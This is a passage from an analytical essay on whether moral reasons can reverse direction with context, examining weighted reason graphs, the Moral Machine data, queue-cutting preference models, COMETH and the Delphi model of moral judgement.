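The "max" in the formula prevents a reason from changing direction. Without it, an attenuator of 5 acting on a reason of weight 3 would give −2, turning a reason for the act into a reason against it. The formula returns 0 instead. The other three formulas multiply or divide the default weight by positive numbers, so they can't change its sign either.

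To represent a reversal, the designer has to cancel one reason and add another with the opposite direction. For the worked example, the graph could contain the following:

- the agent's enjoyment is a reason for the act, with a weight of 2
- the fact that someone gets hurt undercuts that reason
- the agent's enjoyment is also a reason against the act, with a weight of 2
- the fact that nobody gets hurt undercuts this second reason
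- the fact that someone gets hurt is a reason against the act, with a weight of 2

The totals are 0 with neither feature, 2 with enjoyment only, −2 with harm only and −4 with both. Adding the baseline of 5 gives 5, 7, 3 and 1, as in the original table. The definitions allow the same fact to appear both for and against an option. The fourth entry is necessary because the format has undercutters but no enablers, so the designer can't directly state that enjoyment counts against an act when someone gets hurt. Under the additive formula, the designer could give the second reason a default weight of zero and make the harm an amplifier.

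A graph built this way passes the four-case test, although every reason in it has a fixed direction.

### Whether the split loses anything

Tucker developed the account of default and context-dependent weights that Alcaraz and colleagues adopt. He defends the idea that reasons can be weighed as if on a balance scale. Dancy finds this picture too atomistic, because a kilogram of butter weighs a kilogram whatever else is on the scale. Tucker replies that even physical weight depends on circumstances, since an object weighs less in space than on Earth. One can first use the context to work out how much each reason weighs, and then compare those weights.

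His definition of holism explicitly includes changes of direction, but he explains departures from the default with enablers, disablers, amplifiers and attenuators, much like those in the graph. Attenuators and disablers can reduce or remove a reason's weight but can't reverse its direction. So his framework also seems to need two steps to explain a reversal: removing the usual support, then giving the same fact weight against the act. If this is a defect, the graph shares it with a leading philosophical version of holism.

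The split doesn't worsen the scores or add quantities to learn. The interaction formula used two coefficients for the effect of enjoyment, 2 and −4, and the graph uses two weights of 2. The split also makes related possibilities easy to express. If the second weight is zero, harm merely disables enjoyment as a reason, and if it is 1, the reversal is weaker.

The graph may lose the connection between the two steps. For a holist, harm makes enjoyment count against the act, and that single change explains both why enjoyment stops supporting the act and why it starts opposing it. In the graph these are separate entries, and someone could delete one and keep the other. Whether this is a fault depends on which account of the beating is right. An atomist would welcome the separation and would probably call the second reason "cruel enjoyment" to mark it as a different fact. A holist can keep the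 label "enjoyment" on both entries and read them as one consideration with two possible directions.

The choice between an atomist and a holist description makes no difference to the verdicts, but it changes the explanation a person would get if they asked the system why an act was wrong, so the dispute is not only about labels. Tucker discusses a similar worry raised by Ralf Bader, who argues that the same fact must not be both a reason and a modifier of other reasons, because some moral theories would then fit both descriptions and the debate between atomists and holists would become trivial. Tucker answers that one description can still be better than the other, as in his example of the man who saves his wife.

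Letting one fact be both a reason and a modifier of other reasons is useful in any case. Suppose that helping Bert alone gives a reason of weight 10, and so does helping Ernie alone, but the two together weigh only 18. Tucker explains this by letting each benefit attenuate the other by 1, so that each weighs 9 when both are present. The graph can express this because a fact can appear once as a reason and again as an attenuator. This also lets it include harm that both counts against a beating and changes what enjoyment contributes, a combination that Guarini's isolation test could not handle.

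### Learning the weights but not the structure

Tucker thinks people can infer the weights of reasons by starting from acts they know to be permissible and asking which weights would explain the pattern. The philosopher Dalia Drai objects that a holist could explain away any counterexample by inventing the right combination of weights and modifiers. Tucker replies that a modifier posited for one case must also work in many others, so a poorly chosen one will have implausible consequences elsewhere.

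Alcaraz and colleagues automate this backwards inference, and their separate validation cases provide the kind of check Tucker describes. They use a genetic algorithm that starts with ten candidate lists of weights and counts how many training cases each list gets right. It tends to keep the better lists, combines parts of some of them, and replaces a randomly chosen weight with a new value between 0 and 5. It repeats this for 100 rounds.

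All the cases in their experiments were synthetic. They generated a large random graph, drew 500 smaller graphs from it as cases, and calculated which of the five options in each case were permissible. They then hid the weights, used 200 cases for training and kept 300 for validation. Accuracy on the validation cases was roughly 90% when the large graph contained 50 considerations, and well above 80% when it contained 100.

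In another experiment, they skipped the training and gave every consideration a weight of 2.5. The table compares the results with those for learned weights on graphs of 50 considerations.

| Formula for final weights | Learned weights | All weights equal |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90.3% | 62.0% |
| Multiplicative | 92.1% | 69.1% |
| First mixed formula | 94.7% | 72.6% |
| Second mixed formula | 94.6% | 72.5% |

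Much of the accuracy therefore comes from the graph's structure, which already specifies the direction of every reason and what modifies it. Alcaraz and colleagues estimate that good weights account for 30 to 40 percentage points, but the learned weights in the table add only 22 to 28.

People have to supply that structure. Alcaraz and colleagues suggest that domain experts, such as professional ethicists, could describe which considerations are present in each case and how they relate. The algorithm then learns how much each matters. If the experts list enjoyment only as a reason for an act, the algorithm can reduce its weight to zero, but it can't learn that enjoyment sometimes counts against the act.

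The experts could try to avoid this by listing every fact both for and against the act and letting every other fact undercut each of those reasons. With 20 facts, that makes 40 reasons and 760 undercutters, eight times as many considerations as the largest graph tested. An undercutter with any weight above zero cancels its target, so the algorithm could almost never switch off the unnecessary ones. Attenuators would be easier to learn under the additive formula, because a small attenuator has only a small effect.

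The two learning methods also handle surprising verdicts differently. In a further experiment, Alcaraz and colleagues replaced the correct answer in each training case with a random one, with a probability of up to 40%. Average accuracy never fell below 90%, which they count as an advantage over GenEth, because GenEth needs consistent data. But if only three of the 200 training cases contain evidence of a reversal, and the graph cannot represent it, the algorithm can get those three wrong and still get 197 right. GenEth would stop at the contradiction and prompt the ethicist to say what distinguishes the cases. Its need for consistent data therefore makes it more useful for finding reversals that nobody anticipated.

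Inferring weights from verdicts also assumes that a single number describes each reason. Tucker argues in *The Weight of Reasons* that each reason needs at least two, one for how well it makes an act permissible and another for how well it makes an act required. His example is a choice between a nice dinner out and a donation that would do more good. Both seem permissible, because the pleasure of the dinner can justify going without requiring it. In the graph, both options are permissible only if their totals are exactly equal, so a slightly larger donation would make the dinner forbidden. An algorithm trained on people's verdicts about many such choices might then adjust the weights or use modifiers to keep the totals equal, and a researcher could mistake these adjustments for sensitivity to context.

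### Graphs in which arguments attack each other

Some recent work stores moral considerations without labelling them as for or against an act. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a dissertation on norms for systems that learn from rewards, both build on formal argumentation.

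*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* defines a basic argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. One argument defends another by defeating an objection to it. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* adds weights to the arguments and derives the strength of each attack from them. Each side of a dilemma then appears as a different set of mutually compatible arguments, and the weights help to choose between the sets.

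In this format, a fact can reverse direction without a second entry. Suppose someone objects that an outing would be pointless. The fact that the agent would enjoy it defeats the objection, and so defends the outing. Now suppose someone objects that a blow struck in self-defence was cruel, and the reply is that the agent struck it reluctantly. The fact that the agent enjoyed it defeats the reply, so the objection stands. Enjoyment defeats an argument in both cases, but it supports the outing and counts against the blow.

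The disadvantage is that researchers can't read a fact's direction from its label, whereas they can in the graph of Alcaraz and colleagues. To find out which way enjoyment counts, they have to work out which arguments survive with and without it in each context, as in the four-case test.

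## Models fitted to human judgements: the Moral Machine, queue-cutting and COMETH

People who use GenEth or draw a weighted graph decide which way each reason counts before the program learns anything. Researchers can also collect verdicts from many people and fit a model that learns the directions from them. If people's judgements contain reversals, where a reason changes direction with context, a flexible enough model might learn them. The datasets below contain many interactions but no clear reversal, partly because nobody designed them to test for one.

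### Adding up lives in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that asks people whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. The car either stays in its lane or swerves, and each choice kills a different group. The groups are drawn from 20 kinds of character, including girls, female doctors, criminals and dogs. Pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally, or there may be no crossing signal.

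The Moral Machine site collected about 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analysed the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

The usual model gives each kind of character a fixed value and adds up the values in each group. It then converts the totals into a probability:

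P(save left group) = e^(v_left) / (e^(v_left) + e^(v_right))

If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%, and if the left group's total is higher by 1, it is 73%. Agrawal and colleagues added two terms, one for whether saving a group requires the car to swerve and one for whether the group is crossing illegally. They called the result the hybrid model.

In the hybrid model, crossing illegally counts against saving a group by the same amount whoever is crossing. One reason can outweigh another, but no reason can change direction. For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues trained a neural network with three hidden layers, which could learn any interaction between the same facts. The table shows how well each model predicted decisions about dilemmas outside its training data.

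| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Values of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Hybrid model | 75.6% |
| Hybrid model with interactions added | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| The most common response to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is a ceiling on how well any model can predict the responses, because people disagree about the same dilemma and no model can match both answers. It is calculated from those same responses, so it is not a prediction about new dilemmas.

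The network outperformed the hybrid model by only 1.2 percentage points. But a small average gain doesn't rule out large errors in rare cases, as the worked example showed when nine in ten acts were harmless. So it matters which interactions the network found that the hybrid model missed.

### What the neural network found

To find out which interactions the network had learned, Agrawal and colleagues looked for the dilemmas where the network and the hybrid model disagreed most, worked out what those dilemmas had in common, and added a term for it to the hybrid model. They repeated this until the simpler hybrid model predicted decisions as well as the network did.

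The largest disagreements involved a person crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally in the other lane. The hybrid model often predicted that people would kill the human, but most people saved the human. The model made this error because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together exceeded the difference in value between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a term that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals.

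They compared the simple model with the network rather than with the raw data because the data contain errors. In one dilemma, the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and would hit a dog and three cats if it swerved. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents chose to kill the people. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% made that choice.

Agrawal and colleagues treat the odd result as noise. It is hard to believe that this particular mix of people should die to save three cats and a dog, but sampling error can't explain the figure either. If the true rate were 17%, as the network predicted, a sample of 649 people would almost always come within about 3 points of it. Something else must have gone wrong, such as repeated or automated responses.

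If a reason reversed in one rare combination of circumstances, this method would probably miss it, because the network would smooth the reversal away and the researchers would dismiss the raw data as noise. Researchers can tell an error from a real exception by putting the dilemma to new people. Agrawal and colleagues did this for three of the interactions they found, recruiting 2,086 participants for preregistered experiments.

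One interaction concerns criminals. In the original data, when the car was heading for a human and there was no signal, 79% of respondents saved a man over a dog, but only 44% saved a criminal over a dog. In the new experiment, participants choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 9 to 24 percentage points less often than other humans.

Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as moral exclusion, in which people withhold from criminals a protection they give to other humans. In the terms used here, being a criminal would disable the reason to favour humans over animals. Their final model suggests a weaker effect. Leaving aside further terms for the car's position and the signal, it adds a bonus of 1.034 for a human facing an animal and a penalty of 0.727 if that human is a criminal. The penalty cancels about 70% of the bonus, so it attenuates the reason without reversing it. In some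 dilemmas the verdict still favours the dog, because the model also gives the criminal a lower individual value than the dog.

The other two interactions concern crossing signals. The table gives some of the original Moral Machine figures for them.

| Change to the dilemma | Who is in the car's path | Share of respondents saving those in the car's path |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing illegally instead of legally | a boy, with an old man in the other lane | falls from 88% to 64% |
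| Crossing illegally instead of legally | the same boy, after an adult joins each side | falls from 88% to 52% |
| No signal, compared with the average for legal and illegal crossing | an old man, with an old woman in the other lane | falls from 40% to 24% |
| No signal, compared with the average for legal and illegal crossing | an old woman, with an old man in the other lane | rises from 53% to 57% |

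Crossing illegally counts against the boy in both of the first two rows, but more heavily when an adult is with him, so the adult's presence is an amplifier. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who may not know they are doing wrong.

The replication of this result is harder to interpret. Agrawal and colleagues write that participants again penalized an illegally crossing child less when no adult was there, and three of the four differences they had predicted were statistically significant. But their results table lists 71% of participants saving the illegally crossing boy in the car's path with the adult present and 64% without. The column headings are probably swapped, since the text and the original data both have the opposite pattern. The significance test can't confirm this because it shows only that the two percentages differ, not which condition had the higher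 one.

The last two rows come closest to a change of sign. Removing the signal lowers the old man's chances and slightly raises the old woman's. The new experiment confirmed the fall for men, but the rise for women was small enough to be due to chance.

Even if the rise is real, it may not mean that any reason changed direction. A missing signal leaves people unsure whether someone is crossing legally. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that respondents want to save the woman and so give her the benefit of the doubt, while they assume that the man in front of the car is at fault. On that account, crossing illegally counts against both pedestrians, but respondents more readily believe that the man did it.

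### A change of sign that may mean nothing

A clearer change of sign appears in a model that Agrawal and colleagues built only for comparison. They started with the hybrid model's terms and their two-way and three-way interactions, 1,562 terms in all, and repeatedly discarded those whose weights were not reliably different from zero, until 181 remained.

This model gives no weight to a cat on its own, but it gives a weight of −0.052 to a criminal together with a cat, and 0.176 to a man, a woman and a cat. Taken literally, these weights mean that a cat counts against saving a group with a criminal in it and in favour of saving a group with a man and a woman in it.

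The sign change in the fitted formula is weak evidence that people think this way. With 15 million decisions, even a tiny mismatch between a model and the data can produce a weight that is reliably different from zero. This model also lacks the term that favours humans over animals, so the weights for cats may be compensating for its absence. It predicted 75.8% of decisions correctly, hardly better than the hybrid model it started from. The sign change is still a reason to run the four-case test on people, with and without the cat in each group.

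The Moral Machine was unlikely to reveal reasons that change direction with context. Most of its features are kinds of people and animals whose lives are at stake, and the chance to save a life usually counts in favour of doing so. The dilemmas do not mention enjoyment, promises or consent, which holists use in many of their examples.

### A network tested on simulated respondents

A neural network can also beat a simpler model for reasons unrelated to context. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) compares a network with a hierarchical Bayesian model that Kim and colleagues developed for the Moral Machine in 2018. The Bayesian model gives each person their own weights for features such as youth or obeying the law, and assumes that these weights follow a bell-shaped distribution across the population. This lets it combine a person's few answers with information about the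 group.

The comparison used simulated populations of 3,000 respondents, each of whom faced 13 dilemmas. The researchers varied how skewed the distribution of weights was. The network predicted decisions better than the Bayesian model when the weights were skewed. The Bayesian model was given the population's true averages and correlations, but its assumption of a bell-shaped distribution was false in those cases.

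But every simulated respondent chose by adding up weighted features, so the data contained no reversals for either model to learn. The network's advantage came from differences in the weights between people, not between contexts.

The two kinds of variation are easy to confuse in real data. Suppose some people think enjoyment always counts in favour of an act and others think it always counts against it. If most of the first group judged picnics and most of the second judged beatings, the combined data would show a reversal that nobody believed in. Researchers can avoid this by assigning people to contexts at random or by asking the same people about all four cases.

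### When people accept queue-cutting

Studies of everyday rules cover more varied circumstances than the Moral Machine. Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people when it is acceptable to cut in line in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022). They recruited 407 participants and kept the data from the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant judged scenarios set in one of three places: a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6).

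In the deli scenarios, for example, one customer has dropped his spoon and wants another, one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, and one simply wants a sandwich. Participants answered yes or no when asked whether the person could skip the queue. They rated, on a scale from −50 to 50, how the act would affect the person cutting, the people at the front, middle and back of the queue, and everyone in it combined. They also judged how people would fare if everyone in that situation cut in line.

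Approval of cutting in line varied by degrees across scenarios. A simple rule that people may cut only if they don't want the main service, such as buying food at the deli, did not explain this variation. Under that rule, either nearly everyone or nearly no one would accept cutting in each scenario. People were less willing to accept cutting when they thought its effects were worse, and their answers to the question about everyone doing it were the best single predictor of their verdicts.

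One evaluation, the benefit to the person cutting, had no detectable effect on the verdict. An average effect of zero can hide opposite effects in different contexts, as in the worked example, but that is less likely here because Awad and colleagues tested the evaluations separately in each scenario. They conclude that participants generally thought about the disadvantages to others and ignored the benefit to the cutter.

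They also found that verdicts at the airport differed from those at the deli and the bathroom, and inferred that location can influence the verdict directly. But the reasons for cutting also differed between locations. For example, nobody at the deli had a flight to catch. Researchers would need to test the same reason in several locations to separate the two effects.

The same change would let them look for reversals. For example, knowing someone at the front of the queue might count in favour of joining a spouse who is already ordering for both people at a deli, but against joining a friend outside a bathroom, where it could look like favouritism. Both situations are among the 25 scenarios, but to find a reversal, researchers would need to compare each with an otherwise identical version in which the newcomer knows nobody.

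### Preferences that depend on context

Awad and colleagues represented the judgements with an extension of conditional preference networks, or CP-nets. A CP-net records preferences that hold when everything else is equal and may depend on other facts. For example, someone might prefer red wine to white if the meal is meat.

This format can express a reversal directly, unlike GenEth's clauses or the graph of Alcaraz and colleagues. If the same person prefers white wine to red with fish, changing red to white improves a meal with fish but makes the other meal worse. The two preference statements correspond to the two minimal pairs in the four-case test.

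The extended version, called a SEP-net, has three kinds of variable. Scenario variables record the place and the reason for cutting. Evaluation variables record estimates, such as how much worse off the people in the queue would be. The preference variable is the final judgement, which can depend on both other kinds of variable. A person who judges from the place alone is following a quick rule, while one who first estimates the consequences is deliberating.

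In their example, John never lets anyone cut in line at the airport, for security reasons. Elsewhere, he lets people cut in when he is on time but not when he is late.

| | John is on time | John is late |
|---|---|---|
| At the airport | refuse | refuse |
| Elsewhere | allow | refuse |

John's answer depends on context, but none of his reasons needs to change direction. Being late counts against letting someone in, and at the airport the security risk is enough to decide his answer whether or not he is late.

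The network that Awad and colleagues built from their data has the same limitation. Its only preference is between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", so only the verdict changes with context. To record that a reason had reversed, the network would need a preference about the reason itself, such as whether it is better for the newcomer to know someone at the front, with a separate entry for each context. The format allows such entries, but the yes/no questions provided no data for them.

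### How well the preference model predicts

In a short summary of the study's 2024 journal version, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of their model with standard machine-learning methods. They repeatedly trained each model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-Table | 78.7% | 22 ms |
| XGBoost (a combination of many decision trees) | 78.7% | 109 ms |
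| SEP-SVM | 78.3% | 259 ms |
| Random forest (another combination of trees) | 76.5% | 303 ms |
| Vorace (a combination of neural networks) | 71.7% | about 3 minutes |
| Support vector machine | 71.2% | about 6 seconds |

According to the summary, the new model outperforms standard methods, but its best version only matches XGBoost's accuracy, though it trains faster and people can read its structure. XGBoost's decision trees can represent interactions and reversals, so the tie is no evidence that the preference network found a kind of context-dependence that XGBoost missed.

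SEP-Table divides each evaluation into four ranges and records the most common verdict for each combination of ranges in the data. This resembles the lookup table that Guarini thought an extreme holist would need. A full table for seven evaluations would have 4⁷ = 16,384 rows, but the study collected only about 2,500 judgements. The model can still do well because people's evaluations of a scenario tend to rise and fall together, so most combinations never occur.

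### Exceptions to a rule

The MoralExceptQA benchmark uses queue-cutting to test language models. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes the benchmark's scenarios, which vary the length of the delay, how badly off the person would be if they had to wait, and whether cutting would violate the purpose of the queue. The last depends partly on whether the person has already waited and received what they came for. The scenarios are set in delis, bathrooms, airports and classrooms. The study had 403 participants.

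The scenarios contain different kinds of exception. One person urgently needs sugar because she is diabetic. It is natural to say that cutting is still unfair to the others but that her need outweighs the reason to wait. Another person waited in the queue for an apple and found that it was rotten. He has already taken his turn, which arguably disables the reason to wait, meaning that the usual objection to cutting does not apply to him at all.

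A model that answers "yes" to both questions has identified two exceptions but has not shown that it can distinguish them. Researchers could also ask whether the person owes the others an apology, since the person may owe one if the reason was outweighed but need not if it was disabled.

Neither case is a reversal, because in neither does the existence of the rule count in favour of breaking it, as it does in Dancy's example of someone protesting against an intrusive law. In a queue, a protester might cut in line because the queue is segregated by race. A benchmark of ordinary exceptions can test whether a model applies rules too rigidly, but not whether it understands cases like this one.

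### How COMETH learns moral contexts

COMETH is a system that tries to learn from human judgements which circumstances change the acceptability of an act. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, built it around three rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality: do not kill, do not deceive and do not break the law. They chose two core actions for each rule:

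- performing euthanasia and killing to protect someone or something
- lying to support someone and lying out of self-interest
- stealing and taking part in an illegal protest

They wrote 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six actions, partly with GPT-4. In each one, somebody other than the participant performs the action. The 101 participants were divided into six groups, so about 17 people judged each scenario. They could answer "blame", "neutral" or "support".

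COMETH first uses a language model to reduce each scenario to a short description of the act. It then groups similar descriptions, so that it compares thefts with other thefts rather than with cases of euthanasia. Within each group, it sorts the scenarios into "moral contexts" according to how people judged them.

It processes the scenarios one at a time. For each new scenario, it compares the proportions of blame, neutral and support, written P, with the proportions Q in each context it has already created. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

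D(P, Q) = Σ P(r) × log(P(r) / Q(r))

where the sum runs over the three responses r. The divergence is 0 if the proportions are identical and grows as they move apart. If the smallest divergence is below 0.12, the scenario joins the closest context. Otherwise it starts a new one. COMETH also merges contexts whose proportions have become very similar.

In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night. The responses were 18% blame, 24% neutral and 59% support. One context had averages of 8%, 33% and 59%. The divergence between these two distributions is about 0.06, so the scenario belongs in that context.

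The small number of judgements makes some of these assignments unreliable. Morlat and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.12 using simulated scenarios with 1,000 judgements each. With only 17 judgements, a scenario whose true proportions exactly matched an existing context would exceed the threshold about one time in eight. Some contexts may therefore exist only because of who happened to answer, although merging should remove some of them.

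### How COMETH explains and predicts a judgement

To explain the contexts, COMETH prompts a language model to list short descriptive features that the scenarios in each context share, such as "armed attacker" or "explicit consent". The prompt forbids evaluative words such as "justified". The language model then marks each feature as present or absent in every scenario, and COMETH learns how much weight to give each feature when assigning scenarios to contexts.

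For a scenario without human judgements, COMETH uses these features to choose a context and predicts that context's most common response. It can also show which features led to the choice. For example, a mention of explicit consent tends to place a euthanasia scenario in a context where most people supported the act.

COMETH's predictions matched the most common human response about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models that judged the scenarios directly. For both methods, Morlat and colleagues used the same three models, the largest of which was Qwen3-Next-80B.

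This comparison overstates COMETH's advantage. The language models' average accuracy was no better than the one-third expected from guessing at random among three responses, partly because Llama 8B often failed to give one of the permitted answers. The largest model was right about 45% of the time. None of the three models was among the strongest available at the time. COMETH also learned from human judgements of the same six actions, while the language models received only a prompt.

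A fairer test would compare COMETH with a rule that always predicts the most common response to each core action, because that rule also uses human data but ignores context. Morlat and colleagues did compare their method for assigning scenarios to contexts with other methods that could learn from features. On a separate set of 50 scenarios about stealing, using features extracted by GPT-4, their method chose the right context 82% of the time, compared with 54% for the best alternative.

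That result may be too high. Morlat and colleagues describe holding back two scenarios at a time when fitting the weights, but not when extracting the features. The held-back scenarios may therefore have influenced which features the system used.

### Does a learned context capture a reversed reason?

COMETH's contexts are groups of similar verdicts, so two thefts can share a context because people disapproved of them equally, even if for unrelated reasons. Ordinarily, "context" includes facts such as the harm an act does, which help determine whether enjoyment counts for or against the act.

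Suppose people's standards vary as they did in the worked example, so that the four acts receive support from 62.5%, 87.5%, 37.5% and 12.5% of judges, and the rest respond with blame. With enough judges, these proportions are just far enough apart for COMETH to put each act in its own context. The table compares this result with the one for the additive scores, 5 + 2F − 4C, in which enjoyment always counts in favour.

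| Support in the context | Act it contains if enjoyment reverses | Act it contains if enjoyment always counts in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | enjoyable and harmless | enjoyable and harmless |
| 62.5% | harmless only | harmless only |
| 37.5% | harmful only | enjoyable and harmful |
| 12.5% | enjoyable and harmful | harmful only |

COMETH creates the same four contexts either way. Finding them therefore gives no information about whether a reason has reversed.

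COMETH's later stage could in principle recover this information from which acts belong to which context. It has several contexts for each action, which provide the multiple prototypes that a learner needs to represent a reversal. If it learned that enjoyment is typical of the contexts with the most and the least support, it could predict that enjoyment raises support for a harmless act and lowers it for a harmful one. A researcher could check this by comparing predicted support with and without enjoyment.

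We could not tell from the 60% accuracy figure whether COMETH had learned this, because the figure depends only on the most common response. In both columns, that response is support for the two harmless acts and blame for the two harmful ones.

COMETH's method of choosing features creates a further problem. Its prompts specify features that are common within one context and absent from the others, and one version rules out any feature that could equally describe scenarios in other contexts. But a consideration that reverses direction is likely to appear in both high-support and low-support contexts. Enjoyment would be typical of both the best and the worst acts in the example, so a language model following these instructions should leave it out. It might offer "cruel enjoyment" instead, which would predict the same verdicts without ever changing direction.

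COMETH's scenarios also make it impossible to test the core actions themselves, because every scenario about lying contains a lie. If many people support a lie told to comfort someone, they may think the dishonesty is outweighed, or they may think it no longer counts against the act. Distinguishing these explanations would require matching scenarios in which the speaker offers the same comfort truthfully.

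A researcher could add these scenarios and ask for features that recur across contexts, but she would also need more participants. In the worked example, enjoyment raises support for a harmless act by 25 points. Even a rise that large would often fail to reach statistical significance with 17 judges per scenario, but would nearly always reach it with 100.

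## Delphi and datasets in which added context overturns a judgement

COMETH learned from 300 scenarios about six kinds of act. Delphi, a language model trained to predict people's moral judgements, learned from about 1.7 million judgements on everyday life. A user enters a short description of an act and can then add a phrase to see whether the answer changes. Delphi answers "it's good" for "helping a friend" but "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news".

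Researchers have since built large datasets of judgements that change when context is added. An added phrase can overturn a judgement by supplying a weightier reason, disabling an existing reason or reversing its direction, but most of the datasets record only which way the judgement moved.

### What Delphi learned from

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues introduced Delphi in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and put a demonstration online that received more than four million queries. They published a revised account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in a journal in 2025. To build Delphi, they started with an 11-billion-parameter language model that already had extra training on common-sense questions, then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines four existing datasets.

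| Source | Number of judgements | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | about 1.5 million | everyday actions and rules of thumb |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | social media posts that may express prejudice |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | short, clear-cut scenarios |

The total overstates how many separate judgements people made. For example, a program turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into a second item, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind". The people who made the judgements were mostly educated white Americans working on crowdsourcing sites.

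For most descriptions, Delphi outputs a short phrase and one of three classes: positive, negative or discretionary (up to the individual). As the worked example showed, three classes can preserve a reversal that yes/no labels would hide. But one of the main accuracy measures loses this advantage because it merges "positive" with "discretionary".

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi correctly judged 92.8% of new examples from the Norm Bank. GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from 2020, scored 60.2% with only the question and 82.8% with worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. Since examples alone raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 points, part of Delphi's lead probably came from having learned what kind of answer crowdworkers gave. The 92.8% also seems lenient, because crowdworkers rated the 1,000 answers behind it as plausible or implausible.

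### Phrases that change the answer

Delphi labels "killing a bear" wrong, but okay if the purpose is to save a child, and wrong if the purpose is to please a child. The natural explanation is that saving a child outweighs the reason not to kill the bear, while pleasing one does not. Delphi also labels mowing the lawn late at night rude, but okay if the person lives in the middle of nowhere. Here the extra phrase looks more like a disabler, since the problem with the noise was that it would disturb the neighbours.

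The examples about phone calls are more informative, because four of them happen to form a complete four-case test.

| | During working hours | Outside working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a call from a friend | okay | rude |
| Ignoring a call from the boss | wrong | okay |

Delphi rates ignoring a friend's call as better during working hours, and ignoring the boss's call as worse. The label changes for both callers in opposite directions, an exclusive-or pattern that no additive model can produce. Neither the Moral Machine data nor the queue-cutting studies contain such a clear example.

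But the time of day is not a basic reason. An atomist can say that doing one's job always counts in favour of an act, and that during working hours this favours ignoring a friend and answering the boss. Working hours then matter only because of what they imply about the job, and atomists already accept that derivative considerations like this can change direction. The example shows that Delphi can represent a change of direction, but not that any basic reason changes direction. It also uses only one wording of each sentence.

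To test this ability more systematically, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that add contexts of varying complexity to simple acts. The added context moved Delphi's judgement in the same direction as people's 100% of the time. Agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the change also had to match.

Direction is the right thing to measure, and perfect agreement is impressive, but the overall figure does not show whether any phrase moved the judgements of two acts in opposite directions, as working hours did with the phone calls.

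Another experiment suggests that a model needs examples that combine actions with context to learn how context affects a judgement. Jiang and colleagues trained one version of Delphi only on simple descriptions, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture of simple and more complex ones, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The second version was more accurate (89.7% against 87.1%), although its training set was one-seventh the size.

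### Phrases that should not change the answer

Visitors to the demonstration soon found answers that depended on the wrong details. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that "becoming a robot" was bad but "becoming a cyborg" was acceptable. People might defend that distinction because a cyborg is still partly human, but it is hard to defend $15 million as a sensible amount to spend on presents.

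A favourable phrase could also lead a model to excuse a terrible act. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of an unusual query that Delphi can get wrong but people rarely would. A model could get the direction of every reason right and still make this mistake. If it had learned that creating jobs is good and genocide is bad, but gave genocide too little weight, adding the two would produce the wrong verdict. It might also have failed to learn that jobs created by a genocide do not count in the genocide's favour at all. We can't tell from the verdict alone which mistake the model made.

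The same difficulty arises with ordinary lawbreaking. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the Delphi team admitting that the model struggles with potentially unlawful acts. The team says that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, but that people may excuse it in an emergency. A model therefore has to recognize when someone has offered an excuse and learn which excuses are good enough.

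Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of irrelevant details by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups, giving 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all of these rights, so changing the group should never change the answer. Delphi's answers denied the right in 1.3% of cases (about 105 sentences). The rate was about 6% for groups defined by socioeconomic status, such as poor or homeless people.

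Adding "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", reduced the overall error rate to 0.2%. Sensitivity to this word isn't necessarily a flaw, because the original sentence could describe the rights people actually have, while the revised one is clearly about the rights they ought to have.

### How the Delphi team responded

Within days of the release, a disclaimer appeared on the demonstration's website, and users later had to accept terms before asking a question, according to Carnegie Council. Jiang and colleagues stress that Delphi predicts the judgements of a particular group of people and is not an authority on what anyone should do. They also developed two revised systems.

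For Delphi+, at least three people checked the answer to each of 78,131 queries selected from the demonstration, many of them about race, gender or other social identities. Training on the corrected answers reduced the error rate on the human rights sentences from 1.3% to 0.7%, and from 0.2% to 0.1% when the sentences were worded with "should". This method fills gaps in the training data only after users have found them.

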